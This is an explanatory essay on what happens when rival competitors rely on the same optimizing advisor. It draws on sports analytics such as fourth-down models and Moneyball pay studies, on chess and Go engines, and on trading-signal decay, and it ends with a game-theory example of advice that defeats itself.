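# What happens to a competitive field when every competitor uses the same optimizing advisor

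## What does it mean for every competitor to have the same advisor?

Professional sports leagues took up analytics, the use of recorded data and statistical models to choose players and tactics, mostly in the last two decades. Chess engines, which are programs that find strong moves, became good enough to help the best players in the late 1990s, and Go programs did the same after 2016. A team or player who gets such help early can gain on rivals, but once the rivals get it too, the whole field works from much the same advice. Something similar may now be starting in hiring, lending and trading, where rival firms consult similar AI systems, and games offer the best-recorded precedent.

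Basketball shows the change most plainly. In the National Basketball Association (NBA), the top North American league, a shot from beyond a line about seven metres from the basket counts three points and a shot from inside it counts two. A player who makes 36% of his threes averages 1.08 points a shot, while one who makes 42% of his long twos averages 0.84. Analysts urged their teams to act on this kind of arithmetic, and the teams did. Neil Paine's *When Did “The Nerds” Start Ruining Each Sport?* reports that threes made up a record 42.3% of all shots partway through the 2024–25 season. The reigning champions, the Boston Celtics, were at 56.1%. In the mid-2000s no team shot threes even half that often.

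People disagree about whether this has spoiled the game. *Are analytics making pro sports less fun?* (Sweet, Harvard Gazette, October 2026) describes the dispute. Charles Barkley, a Hall of Fame player turned broadcaster, blames the flood of threes for a bad league and says "I hate analytics." Kevin Rader, who teaches sports statistics at Harvard, answers that more scoring is generally more exciting and that analytics often leads to more scoring. Judd Cramer, who teaches sports economics there, contrasts an owner of thirty McDonald's restaurants, who is delighted if one of them finds a better way to make french fries, with Major League Baseball, which is not delighted to learn that one club is trying to get its batters hit by more pitches in order to score more runs. The better fries can help all thirty restaurants, but the club's discovery takes wins from other clubs, and if they all copy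 it, nobody is ahead and spectators see more batters hit.

### What an optimizing advisor does

An optimizing advisor is a system that recommends the action with the best expected result. The standard example is fourth down in American football. A team has four attempts, called downs, to move the ball ten yards. On the fourth, it can go for the remaining yards and risk handing over the ball on the spot, or it can kick, either at the goal for three points or far downfield so that the opponent has farther to go to score. Analysts fit a model to past games to estimate the chance of winning from any situation, then use it to compare the options and recommend the one with the highest estimate.

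In a 2023 game, the New England Patriots trailed the Indianapolis Colts by four points in the third quarter. They faced fourth down seventeen yards from the end zone, with three yards to gain. *Analytics, have some humility* (Brill, Yurko and Wyner, 2023) estimated that going for it would work 48% of the time. The Patriots would have a 49.9% chance of winning if it succeeded and a 32.5% chance if it failed, so their overall chance would be 0.48 × 49.9 + 0.52 × 32.5, or about 40.8%. The same calculation for a field goal, which succeeds 90% of the time, gives 39.7%. The advice is therefore to go for it, by a margin of 1.1 percentage points. The paper estimates that coaches in that situation choose the field goal about 85% of the time.

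An edge is the extra success a competitor has because it knows or does something its rivals do not. A coach who follows good advice that others ignore has an edge. Chess players used to get one from a prepared trick that could work against many opponents in turn. According to *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess*, that stopped working once elite players had engines, because a quick check after the game now exposes the trick to everyone.

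Wins in a league are zero-sum because every victory is another team's defeat, but all teams can score more at the same time. *Decomposing Basketball Team Efficiency Using the Four Factors and Shapley Values* (2023) reports that the average NBA offence gained more than 8 points per 100 possessions between 1996–97 and 2024–25, and over that time the average team still won half its games.

A set of choices is an equilibrium if no competitor can gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose every baseball team swings for home runs, and any team that went back to softer, surer hitting on its own would win fewer games. The league is then in equilibrium, even if every owner would rather watch the older style of play.

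Convergence is a measured fall in the differences between competitors' choices, and people often confuse it with a shared trend. *Harder, shorter, sharper, forward* (Carstens, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) analyses 13,018 football matches in ten top men's and women's leagues. Teams in all ten shifted towards shorter, more concentrated passing, while national differences in style persisted. The paper calls this common shift a tactical convergence. Under the stricter definition used here, a common shift is not enough, since ten leagues can all move the same way and stay as far apart as they began. The same applies to the complaint that every NBA team now plays alike. Paine found that each team took at least a third of its shots from three, a share that would have been a record before 2009–10, yet the highest and lowest teams' shares still differed by 22 percentage points.

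### Three things "the same advisor" can mean

Having the same advisor can mean that competitors separately apply the same method, all use the same public tool, or all consult one supplier's system. They are more likely to get identical advice and make the same mistake in the second case than in the first, and most likely in the third.

Teams mostly do their analytics separately. Every team in the National Football League (NFL) now has an analytics department, according to theScore's *Why NFL teams are making smarter fourth-down decisions*, and the departments use broadly the same kind of reasoning on fourth down. In *Using a Special-Purpose Win Probability Model to Improve Fourth-Down Decisions*, Ruscio and Guiliano (2021) ran two well-known models on about 73,000 real plays, and the models agreed on 91.5% of them. Two models that recommended going for it equally often, but at random, would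 have agreed on about 52%. Both models use only field position and yards to go. A third model, which also used the score, the time left, the weather and the strength of the teams, recommended going for it on 31% of plays, compared with 40% and 41% for the simpler models. The choice of inputs therefore matters a good deal, even among people who agree on what to maximize.

Brill and colleagues tested the narrower question of how much the advice depends on which games happened to be played. They refitted one model 101 times on reshuffled versions of the league's history. On 48% of fourth downs from 2018 to 2022, at least 83% of the refitted models gave the same advice as the original, and on 27%, fewer than two thirds did. The Patriots' play is in the second group, with 44% of the refits favoring the field goal. A separate public model, by the analyst Ben Baldwin, rated going for it 3.6 points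 better on that play, while Brill and colleagues' model rated it 1.1 points better. The refits disagreed mostly on decisions where little was at stake, and they nearly always agreed when the estimated gain was above four points.

Real teams probably disagree less than this exercise suggests. Each refit learned from a different imaginary history, whereas analysts at rival teams learn largely from the same few thousand real games. If a tactic happens to look better in those games than it really is, it will look better to every team. Competitors can therefore make correlated errors, which are mistakes they share because their advice has a common source, even when each uses its own computer.

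The same method can correctly give different competitors different advice. *Efficient Frontier Optimization of NBA Shot Selection Using Markov Reward Processes* (2026) applies one method to every NBA team and finds a different best mix of shots for each. But the recommended mixes are generally more alike than the mixes teams actually use, so a league that followed the advice exactly would probably converge somewhat.

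Go is the clearest case of a shared public tool. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol, and in 2017 a program of that type became available to the public. The match between human moves and the algorithm's then rose steeply, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) found the same rise in 749,190 professional moves, and also found that play improved, most of all early in the game. Professionals now train daily with free programs such as KataGo, but they play from memory and lose much of what they studied. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, matches the AI's choice a little over 37% of the time, according to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*.

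At the 2026 men's football World Cup, FIFA, the sport's governing body, and the computer maker Lenovo offered all 48 teams the same AI assistant, Football AI Pro. FIFA (2026) presented it as a way to level the field, since deep analysis normally depends on a team's money, and ruled out its use during live play. Every team had used it by the end of the group stage, according to FIFA's *New innovations developed with Technology Partner Lenovo shine* (2026). Axios' *The World Cup's AI assist* (2026) reported that a team could ask how opponents had fared against a particular defensive style or what formation might work best. Two teams about to meet could therefore each ask the same system, with the same match data, how to beat the other. FIFA's figure covers only how many teams used the assistant, not how similar its answers were or how many coaches acted on them.

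Competitors have fewer ways to differ as they move from separate analysts to a public engine to a single supplier. Teams with their own analysts choose their own data, inputs and formulas, and a coding error affects only the team that made it. Users of a public engine make smaller choices, such as which version to run and how long to let it search, and they can check its suggestions against a rival engine. Clients of a single supplier control little beyond how they word their questions. The supplier chooses the data and the model, and a flaw in either can affect every client at once.

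An experiment on large language models, the kind of AI behind most current assistants, gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 301 people and 16 models to name things such as any city in the world or any colour. With no reward for matching, two people gave the same answer 14% of the time, two different models 36%, and two copies of one model 58%. The order of these figures is what one would expect, but their sizes may not carry over, because naming a city is very different from choosing a formation and newer models have replaced many of those tested in November 2025.

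This order does not hold for every purpose. A chess engine with fixed settings will usually pick the same move in the same position, while an assistant that generates text partly at random can answer one question in two ways. Two rivals who give a fully deterministic program the same input get the same output, which Ballestero and colleagues point out is the worst possible result when the rivals needed to choose differently. A public engine can therefore give more uniform advice than a supplier's chatbot, though the supplier's clients are still less able to notice when the advice is wrong.

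### Why sport is good evidence, and where it misleads

Sport has stable rules, clear results and nearly complete records, whereas in most industries outsiders can't see a firm's decisions or tell whether they were good. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, compared more than 11.6 million decisions by elite chess players with the choices of strong engines. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* covers over 118,000 professional Go games from four centuries.

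It is also known when Go players adopted AI. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021), in an early draft of the Go study, said they chose the game partly because in other fields it is hard to judge a single decision and to isolate what AI contributed to it. Go also has something like a control group. Bilalić and colleagues describe work by Shin and colleagues on players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs. Those players did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

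The timing of changes can also be evidence against the expected story. In chess, Bilalić and colleagues found that the quality of elite play mostly rose steadily over four decades, without distinct jumps. Only the youngest top players improved markedly in the late 1990s, and the neural-network engines of recent years had made no significant difference to the best players. A limitation of all this work is that when an engine grades the play, copying the engine counts as improvement. This is mostly fair because engines are now so much stronger than people, but it makes it hard to distinguish playing better from playing more alike.

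The lessons from leagues apply less well to other fields on the question of whether the field as a whole gains or loses. Advice can't change the total number of wins in a league, but firms that hire or lend can all do better or all do worse. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each do best by adopting a more accurate shared algorithm, yet end up with worse hires than if neither had adopted it.

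A league can also change its own rules. Sweet reports that baseball introduced a pitch clock, which cut about half an hour of idle time from each game, and larger bases to encourage stealing. No one can redesign a labour market that quickly. When a whole league follows bad advice, the damage mostly stays inside the sport, but lenders who misjudge risk together can ruin their borrowers as well as themselves.

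### Where the term "algorithmic monoculture" comes from

Kleinberg and Raghavan use "algorithmic monoculture" to mean that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In farming, monoculture means growing a single crop, which lets a single pathogen ruin the whole harvest. Writers on computer security and critics of finance have borrowed the comparison. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who wrote after the recession that lenders' methods of assessing credit had converged and then failed together when the economy changed, like a crop with one weakness.

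Other writers define monoculture more broadly. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) includes reliance on "the same or similar datasets and/or models", and attributes this reliance partly to cost, since few decision-makers can afford to build their own. On that definition, fourth-down models that rival teams fit to the same play records count as monoculture. Research by Bommasani and colleagues, cited in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), gives the broader definition some support, because separate systems built from shared components tend to turn away the same people.

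The farming analogy is also a poor guide to when monoculture does harm. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, firms lose under normal conditions, without anything like a blight. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against settling the matter by a quick analogy with agriculture. One objection to a shared hiring algorithm is that it locks more people out of work. But if 100 candidates apply for 90 jobs, ten go without whether the firms share a ranking or each use their own, though which ten may change. A crop failure, by contrast, leaves less food for everyone. Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that several different algorithms together contain more information than one of equal quality. A single algorithm that pooled them all could do at least as well, but they are unsure that anyone could build it in practice.

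## How long does an advantage last once rivals copy the method?

Suppose a league has 30 teams, and each plays all the others equally often. A new tool adds 5 percentage points to a team's chance of beating a team without it, but has no effect when both teams have it. If k teams have the tool, each of them faces 30 − k teams without it among its 29 opponents, so its chance of winning rises by an average of 5(30 − k)/29 points. Each team without the tool faces k teams that have it, so its chance of winning falls by an average of 5k/29 points.

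| Teams with the tool | Average gain of a team that has it | Average loss of a team that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 points | 0.2 points |
| 10 | 3.4 points | 1.7 points |
| 20 | 1.7 points | 3.4 points |
| 30 | 0 | no such team |

If the tool raises one NBA team's chance of winning each game by five percentage points, that team wins about four more games in an 82-game season. Once ten teams have the tool, each has lost about a third of that advantage, and once all thirty have it, the advantage is gone.

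The incentive to adopt stays the same as rivals copy the method, even though the advantage shrinks. Suppose k of a team's 29 rivals already have the tool. If the team stays out, it loses 5k/29 points on average. If it adopts, it gains 5(29 − k)/29. The difference is 5 points, whatever k is, so the thirtieth team has as much reason to buy the tool to stop losing as an early adopter had to buy it to get ahead. In the only equilibrium, every team has the tool and can expect the same record as if nobody had invented it, but each has paid for it.

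This also makes the edge hard to measure. In any one season, adopters outperform non-adopters by 5 × 30/29, or about 5.2 points, whether there are two adopters or twenty-eight. A researcher who compares teams within a season will therefore find the same return every year until the last team adopts and there are no non-adopters left to compare.

The tool in the example works like a better tactic, since it helps against whoever lacks it. Many well-known methods, including the most famous case in sport, work more like bargain-hunting. The user finds something that others sell too cheaply and buys it. When rivals learn the method, they bid up the price, and the bargain disappears for everybody. A team that never learned the method then suffers little, because the price now reflects the information. So being last can be nearly harmless in a market, whereas with a tactic the last team loses the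 full 5 points.

### Moneyball

Michael Lewis's 2003 book *Moneyball* is about the Oakland Athletics, a baseball club that won far more games than its small payroll would suggest. Lewis attributed this to the general manager, Billy Beane, buying hitters with a skill that other clubs undervalued. Those clubs paid for power, as measured by slugging percentage, which divides the bases a batter gains from his hits by his official attempts, so a home run counts four times as much as a single. Beane looked at on-base percentage, the share of a batter's turns in which he reaches base by any means. Unlike slugging percentage, it counts walks, in which a batter gets first base for free after letting four bad pitches go by.

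The economists Jahn Hakes and Raymond Sauer tested this in *An Economic Evaluation of the Moneyball Hypothesis* (2006). A club that spends its money well should get the same number of wins from the last dollar it spends on each skill, so they compared what each skill adds to wins with what it adds to salary. Audette (2020) reports their estimates beside his own in *A Replication and Cross-Validation*.

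"An Economic Evaluation of the Moneyball Hypothesis" used 150 team-seasons to relate each baseball team's winning percentage to its own on-base and slugging averages and those of its opponents. Ten extra points of on-base percentage (.340 instead of .330) went with about 3.3 more wins over a 162-game season, and ten extra points of slugging with about 1.5. The paper also related each hitter's salary to his averages from the year before, allowing for playing time, position and bargaining rights. In 2000–2003, ten points of on-base percentage went with 0.8% more salary and ten points of slugging with 2.5%, so clubs paid about three times as much for slugging even though it added fewer than half as many wins. In 2004, the first season after Moneyball was published, the figures were 3.7% for on-base percentage and 2.2% for slugging, much closer to what the wins would justify.

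The evidence that this market corrected itself in a single winter is thin, though it looks that way and people often say it did. The 2004 coefficient of 3.7 is estimated from 340 players and has a large standard error of 1.6. If nothing had changed, chance alone would produce a jump of that size about one time in ten.

A year later Hakes and Sauer, in *The Moneyball Anomaly and Payroll Efficiency*, extended the data to cover 1986–2006. They also replaced the two averages, which overlap because both count singles, with three cleaner measures: batting average, power (bases per hit), and "eye", the rate at which a batter walks or is hit by a pitch. Clubs had been underpaying for eye since long before Beane's time. The longer data still showed a correction in pay, "with some important caveats". One is that the reward for eye spiked in 2004, then fell back to its 2003 level by 2006.

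Baumer and Zimbalist (2014) had six more seasons of data and better contract records for *Quantifying Market Inefficiencies in the Baseball Players' Market*. They estimated how much a 1% improvement in each skill adds to a hitter's salary, and divided that by how much it adds to a team's runs. If clubs paid for every skill in proportion to the runs it produces, the two columns below would match.

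| Seasons | Pay relative to runs, eye | Pay relative to runs, power |
|---|---|---|
| 1985–1997 | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| 1998–2002 | 0.48 | 1.52 |
| 2003–2007 | 1.04 | 1.27 |
| 2008–2012 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

Just before *Moneyball* was published, clubs paid about three times as much for power as for plate discipline. By 2008–2012 they paid nearly the same for each. Ten more points of walk rate added about $36,000 a year to the pay of an average outfielder on the open market in 2000 and about $125,000 in 2010.

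Baumer and Zimbalist conclude that the market had corrected by 2006, and that 2004 was a temporary spike in a change that took decades. They seem right about 2004, but a change over decades is harder to reconcile with their table, where the reward for eye is flat until 2002 and then doubles. They do point out that the reward had started to rise in 2002 and 2003, before anyone could have read *Moneyball*, and their formal test finds no clear break at any date. The data are probably too noisy to distinguish a slow change from one that took four or five years.

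They also rechecked a side claim by Hakes and Sauer, that payroll predicts wins better now that clubs know what they are buying. With the league's official payroll figures, payroll explains 17% of the variation in winning percentage in 1985–1997, 30% in 1998–2002, 26% in 2003–2007 and 17% in 2008–2012, so there is no upward trend.

### How much of the story survives

Audette's replication reproduces the 2004 jump in the reward for on-base percentage, but in his data the reward falls in 2005–2008 and again in 2009–2012, to levels he can't distinguish from zero, then rises in 2013–2017. From year to year it moves above and below the reward for slugging with no pattern. His estimates, from an undergraduate thesis, are rougher than Baumer and Zimbalist's because he had to use players' ages as a stand-in for their contract status. Still, they are a good reason not to read much into any one season,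 including 2004.

Yashiki and Nakazono (2021), in *Moneyball Revisited*, object to comparing on-base percentage and slugging point for point, because teams differ by about 15 points on the first and 29 on the second. When they rescaled both measures by their typical spread, using the 1989–2018 seasons, slugging contributed more to wins, 0.44 against 0.36. That gap widened after 2003, yet salaries rewarded the two skills about equally. They conclude that clubs paid players efficiently until *Moneyball* was published and that pay may have become less efficient since.

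Their own numbers don't really support the first half of that claim. Before the book, on-base percentage and slugging contributed almost equally to wins (0.42 and 0.44 on the rescaled measure), but slugging affected salaries more than four times as much (0.24 against 0.05). This is the mispricing Lewis described, in different units. For the years after the book, the result depends on how one measures pay. With salaries in plain dollars, teams paid about two thirds more for on-base percentage than for slugging for the same contribution to wins, which would mean they overcorrected. With the logarithm of salary, which most of this literature uses, the difference is about 15%, and the market looks roughly right.

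Rivals could quite plausibly overshoot. Baumer and Zimbalist point out that if every club chases walks until they cost more than they are worth, a general manager who ignores statistics gains a temporary advantage. This cannot happen with the 5-point tool.

A more damaging objection is that only free agents, who can sign with any club, have a market price in the ordinary sense. A club sets a player's pay more or less on its own for his first three years, usually near the league minimum, and an arbitrator has a say for the next three. He can become a free agent only after six years. Pinheiro and Szymanski (2022), in *All Runs Are Created Equal*, used every event in every game from 1996 to 2015 to work out how many runs a walk, a single or a home run is worth. Free agents' pay matched the runs they contributed, wherever those runs came from, both before and after *Moneyball* was published.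 Holmes, Simmons and Berri, in *Moneyball and the Baseball Players' Labor Market*, likewise found that new free-agent contracts did not become more closely tied to on-base percentage after 2003.

If these two teams of economists are right, the open market offered no bargain that rivals could eliminate by copying Oakland, and Oakland won for some other reason. The free-agent studies don't all agree, however. *Beyond Moneyball* (Congdon-Hohman and Lanning, 2017) compared the free agents of 1998–2000 with those of 2008–2010. On-base percentage had no statistically significant effect on pay in the earlier group but did in the later one. The increase was not itself significant, while the fall in the reward for slugging was. Because free agents are a small group, these data could easily miss a modest mispricing.

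All of this work infers the advantage from salaries. Ramy Elitzur, an accounting professor at the University of Toronto, instead counted the clubs that used the method and looked at how they performed. According to the Rotman School of Management's summary of his study, *Rotman paper shows baseball data analytics only an advantage when few used it*, two clubs used the method between 1997 and 2001, five by 2002, and more than three quarters of the league by 2013. The advantage was strongest up to 2003 and had disappeared by 2008.

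The advantage disappeared faster than the 30-team example would predict. With five adopters, the formula gives each a gain of 4.3 points. With 23, it still gives 1.2 points, or about two wins a season, yet the clubs Elitzur classified as users had lost their advantage five years before he counted 23 of them. Higher prices may have removed part of the advantage, since a club can pay more for walks without having a statistics department. Another possible explanation is that two wins a season is too little to detect among 30 clubs. The most direct estimate available is that the advantage was no longer measurable about five years after publication, but this depends on one researcher's judgement of which clubs counted as users.

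Oakland's method was also unusually easy to copy. Anyone can look up a hitter's walks, and a bestseller explained how to use them. Elitzur advises anyone with a built-in advantage "don't ever talk about it". Baumer and Zimbalist note that clubs now guard their analysts' work closely, which may slow the copying.

### What an analyst is worth when every team has some

Clubs kept hiring analysts after walks stopped being underpriced. In *Statheads are the best free agent bargains in baseball*, Lindbergh and Arthur (2016) used staff directories to count full-time analysts in Major League Baseball, and found 44 in 2009, 75 in 2012 and 156 in 2016. At least a third of the clubs had nobody doing mainly statistical work in 2009, but every club had somebody by 2016.

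They then predicted each club's results from its recent record, payroll, market size and young talent. Clubs that already had an analyst in 2009 beat their predictions in 2012–2014 by more than seven wins a season relative to clubs that had none. Other versions of the model gave smaller figures, though mostly above two wins. Even two wins would be a bargain, because Lindbergh and Arthur estimated that a five-person department's pay came to about $350,000 a year and that the same money would buy roughly a thirtieth as much from free agents.

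In 2009 and 2012, clubs with low payrolls tended to employ more analysts, but by 2016 clubs with high payrolls did. A poor club that finds a cheap source of wins can lose that advantage because rivals copy the method, and also because richer rivals can pay more for the people who know how to use it.

The edge in baseball may well have lasted beyond that. Arthur (2020), in *Analytics Is Still The Best Way To Win*, judged that adding analysts still brought substantial rewards. INFORMS (2021), the professional society for operations research, published a comparison in which the size of a club's analytics staff correlated with winning more strongly than its payroll did. This correlation can't separate the effect of good analysis from that of good management, since a well-run club probably hires more analysts and also does other things well.

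The most careful study of the question, *The Effect of Basketball Analytics Investment* (Wang, Sarker and Hosoi, 2025), uses the number of analysts at each NBA team in twelve of the seasons from 2009–10 to 2023–24, a total of 360 team-seasons. The league had 11 analysts at the start of the 2009–10 season and 132 in October 2022. As in baseball, they work in separate departments for rival teams and don't share one system.

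A simple comparison of teams with many analysts and teams with few showed no clear relationship with wins. Wang and colleagues then added fixed effects for team and season. The team effect removes whatever is constant about a team, such as a rich market or a long habit of winning, so each team is compared with itself. The season effect removes whatever affected the whole league in a given year. After also accounting for payroll, experience, coaching, injuries and travel, they found that one more analyst was associated with 1.25 more wins a season, with a wide uncertainty range of about 0.2 to 2.3 wins.

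In the same model, an extra win costs about $9.3 million in player salaries, so an analyst would be worth more than $11 million of payroll. That is hard to believe for one more hire, because it would mean that teams had missed enormous bargains for over a decade despite employing many people to find them. Part of the estimate probably reflects other changes that happen when a team hires analysts, such as the arrival of a new owner or a better general manager. The team effect can't remove the influence of these changes because it only removes what stays the same. The headcount also includes some executives with an analytical reputation, such as Daryl Morey, president of the Philadelphia 76ers, and hiring one of them is different from hiring another programmer.

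Earlier studies give less reason for confidence. Wang and colleagues cite a study of the four big American leagues that found no advantage for teams committed to analytics, though it covered only the 2014 season. They also cite a study of baseball from 2014 to 2017 that controlled for payroll and found a significant effect of research staff only in 2015.

Even if the 1.25 wins are real, the league as a whole gains no wins when all thirty teams hire, since the total is fixed. The season effect compares each team only with its rivals in the same year, so the estimate is the return on having more analysts than the others do. If every team added one, the model would predict no change in any team's wins. As with the 5.2-point gap in the example, the measured return can stay high for years while the average team's edge is zero. Wang and colleagues warn that slow movers risk "being left behind,"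 which is consistent with everyone else standing still.

The study provides little evidence about whether an extra analyst is worth less now than in 2009, because it estimates one return for the whole period, averaging seasons when most teams had no analysts with seasons when nearly all had several. Wang and colleagues do claim diminishing returns, based on a version of the model that uses a curve instead of a straight line. But that curve flattens out for very good and very bad teams whatever the data look like, and when they tested directly for a nonlinear effect of headcount, they found nothing significant.

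### Trading signals

Finance is the closest thing to Moneyball outside sport, because a trading signal also identifies what others have mispriced. Academics regularly publish signals showing that companies with some measurable feature, such as a low price relative to their assets, have earned higher returns than companies without it. Any fund can then trade on the signal. Buying pushes the price up, so the extra return should shrink.

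In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff measured how much 97 signals from published studies weakened after publication. Signals that were partly luck should weaken as soon as the original data end, whether or not anyone has read about them. Any further decline after publication is probably due to traders who learned from the article. Returns were 26% lower after the original sample ended and 58% lower after publication, a difference of 32 percentage points. If anything, this difference underestimates the effect of traders copying the signals, because some may have heard of a signal before it was published, and their trades would then account for part of the 26%.

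More than two fifths of the return survived publication. The signals held up better among stocks that are risky or expensive to trade, where correcting a known mispricing may not be worthwhile for a fund. Contracts slow copying in baseball, where a club locked into a five-year deal can't act on a new idea until the deal ends. McLean and Pontiff also found that after publication a signal's returns move more closely with those of other published signals. This sort of crowding contributed to the losses quantitative funds took together in August 2007.

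AI systems could shorten the delay, because a trader no longer needs to find the article, get the data and build the model. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (2023, later revised), Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang gave a language model news headlines about companies and asked whether each was good or bad for the share price. The answers helped predict later returns, mainly for small companies and after bad news. In later versions of the paper, profits from trading on these answers decline as the use of language models spreads.

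Here the advisor is a public tool, so a rival can copy the method with little more than a subscription and the idea of asking. The decline is consistent with copying, but it is weaker evidence than McLean and Pontiff's. Their 97 signals were published at many different times, so an unrelated change in the market is unlikely to explain the pattern. Language models spread once, over a few years, and other changes in the market during those years could also have caused the decline.

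## What is the best advice when the opponent has it too?

A trading signal stops being good advice once enough traders act on it, but a better tactic can stay useful after every rival has copied it. The difference is how much the value of a choice depends on what other competitors choose. Correcting a plain mistake helps whatever rivals do, but a choice such as where to aim a penalty kick works well only if the opponent doesn't expect it. In a divergence game, each competitor does better by choosing differently from the others, often because those who make the same choice have to share the reward.

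An advisor that names one best action is well suited to correcting mistakes, but it can hurt the people who follow it when an opponent can anticipate their choice or when competitors have to share the reward.

### Correcting a plain mistake

For decades NFL coaches kicked on fourth down far too often. The economist David Romer made the case in *Do Firms Maximize?* (2006). He used the first quarters of games from 1998 to 2000, when teams are mostly trying to score rather than protect a lead, and estimated the expected points from having the ball at each spot on the field. Coaches went for it on fourth down too rarely for him to estimate how often those attempts succeed, so he used third-down plays instead. His estimates favoured going for it on 1,068 fourth downs, and teams kicked on 959 of them. He estimated that these kicks lost a team roughly one game every three seasons.

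This advice was free, but hardly anyone took it for about a decade. The table combines counts from Fox Sports' *Why NFL Offenses Are Going For It on Fourth Down More Than* (2025) with a 2019 figure from ProFootballTalk's *fourth down conversions way up this year* (2020) and a 2025 figure from Fox Sports' *NFL's fourth-down revolution and new rules lead to record-low punts in 2025*.

| Season | Fourth-down attempts | Success rate |
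|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 463 | 48% |
| 2004 | 456 | 48% |
| 2014 | 451 | 46% |
| 2019 | 609 | 45% |
| 2024 | 766 | 57% |
| 2025, with one week left | 837 | 55% |

The move from 16 to 17 games a season in 2021 explains only a little of the rise. Fox Sports dates the change to 2017, when aggressive play on fourth down helped the Philadelphia Eagles win the Super Bowl. Coaches were probably slow to change because fans blame a coach for a failed gamble but barely notice a bad punt. Seeing a rival win a championship may have persuaded them more than the arithmetic did.

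Teams quickly corrected the easiest decisions, those with one yard to go. They went for it on 42% of these plays in 2014 and 71% in 2024, according to Fox Sports, but ProFootballTalk already had the figure at 69% early in the 2020 season. Much of the growth in fourth-down attempts since then has probably come from longer distances and riskier field positions. In 1994, teams ran nine fourth-down plays from inside their own 40-yard line before the fourth quarter. In 2024 they ran 67. At least until recently, though, coaches still went for it too rarely. Brill and colleagues looked at the fourth downs from 2018 to 2022 on which their refitted models nearly all agreed. Coaches were right on 91% of the plays where they should have kicked, but on only 49% of those where they should have gone for it.

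The advice to go for it more often on fourth down still holds when rivals follow it too. The defence can see when the offence lines up to go for it and already tries its hardest to stop the play, so the offence has little surprise to lose. When opponents also go for it more often, a team's own choice between kicking and going for it stays much the same. A coach who went back to punting would still lose some games that he could have won.

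Defences could still undermine the advice by getting better at stopping these plays. Brill and colleagues note that the success rate has not fallen as attempts have risen. That alone is weak evidence, because coaches used to go for it mainly when losing late in a game, often with many yards to gain, and the newer attempts include many easier ones. Plays with one yard to go are a fairer comparison. Teams converted 65% of those in 2014 and 71% in 2024, despite trying far more of them, so offences have more than made up for any improvement in defence. The Eagles' "tush push", in which teammates shove the quarterback forward from behind, may explain part of the rise, since it works much more often than an ordinary play with one yard to go.

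On a close decision, a modest adjustment would be enough to change the advice. For the Patriots' fourth down against the Colts, Brill and colleagues' figures favour going for it if the chance of success is above about 41%, and their estimate was 48%. A defence good enough to lower that chance by seven percentage points would reverse the advice. Teams' conversion rates differ by more than that. PFF's *Identifying the NFL’s most and least aggressive teams on fourth down* reports that from 2021 to 2025 the Kansas City Chiefs converted 67% of their attempts and the Arizona Cardinals 46.9%. Those figures mix short and long distances, but the gap is large enough that a model fitted to the average offence could advise one of these teams well and the other badly.

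The recommendations are also less certain than the charts analysts post during games make them look. Brill and colleagues fitted their win-probability model to 229,635 first-down plays, but those plays come from 4,101 games, and all the plays in a game share the same final result. They estimate that this leaves about half as much information as the same number of independent plays would provide. On 44% of fourth downs, the best option beats the next best by less than one percentage point, and most of those recommendations are uncertain.

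Refitting the model on reshuffled games can't reveal errors that every refit shares. For example, public play records give the distance to go in whole yards, so a model built on them can't distinguish a few inches from a full yard, although the chance of success can differ substantially. Brill and colleagues' model also assumes that the opponent starts 75 yards from the end zone after a kickoff. The NFL then changed its kickoff rules, and by 2025, according to Fox Sports, teams were starting more than five yards closer to the end zone than two years before. A public model not updated for this would mislead all its users in the same direction.

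Even so, coaches who kick on fourth-and-1 out of habit can't take much comfort from the uncertainty, which is mostly about close decisions.

Teams can follow the same sensible advice and still play differently. PFF compared every team's fourth-down decisions from 2021 to 2025 with its own model's recommendations. The Seattle Seahawks' decisions matched the model's 79.8% of the time and the Cleveland Browns' 79.4%, but Seattle went for it 90 times, fewer than any other team, and Cleveland 187 times. The two teams faced different situations, and often the right decision is to kick. The most aggressive coach also changes over time. Dan Campbell's Detroit Lions went for it more than any other team over the five years, but only ninth most in 2025. In late October 2026 the Chicago Bears' Ben Johnson, who used to work for Campbell, was going for it more than Campbell was (Smith, 2026, *Ben Johnson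 is going for it on fourth down even more than*). Two weeks later the season's two most aggressive coaches were those of the Lions and the Patriots (Smith, 2026, *Lions vs. Patriots matches up this year's two most aggressive head coaches*).

### Choices the opponent can anticipate

A coach who decides to go for it still has to choose a play, and the defence can benefit from knowing what his analysts told him. Suppose an offence has two attacks, A and B, and the defence can guard against only one at a time. The table gives the chance that the attack succeeds.

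| | Defence guards A | Defence guards B |
|---|---|---|
| Offence plays A | 50% | 90% |
| Offence plays B | 90% | 30% |

In past games, defenders guarded A 40% of the time, so attack A succeeded 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 90 = 74% of the time and attack B 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 30 = 54%. An advisor that looks for the best expected result recommends A, and a team that switches to playing A every time gains at first. But defenders notice, or consult the same advisor, and start guarding A every time, so A then succeeds only 50% of the time.

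The advisor can't fix this by updating its figures. Now that every defender guards A, the records show that B would succeed 90% of the time, so the advisor recommends B. Defenders use the same advisor, so they guard B, and the attack succeeds 30% of the time. The advisor then recommends A again. Offences that follow its advice alternate between success rates of 50% and 30%, although each recommendation was correct for the games it was based on.

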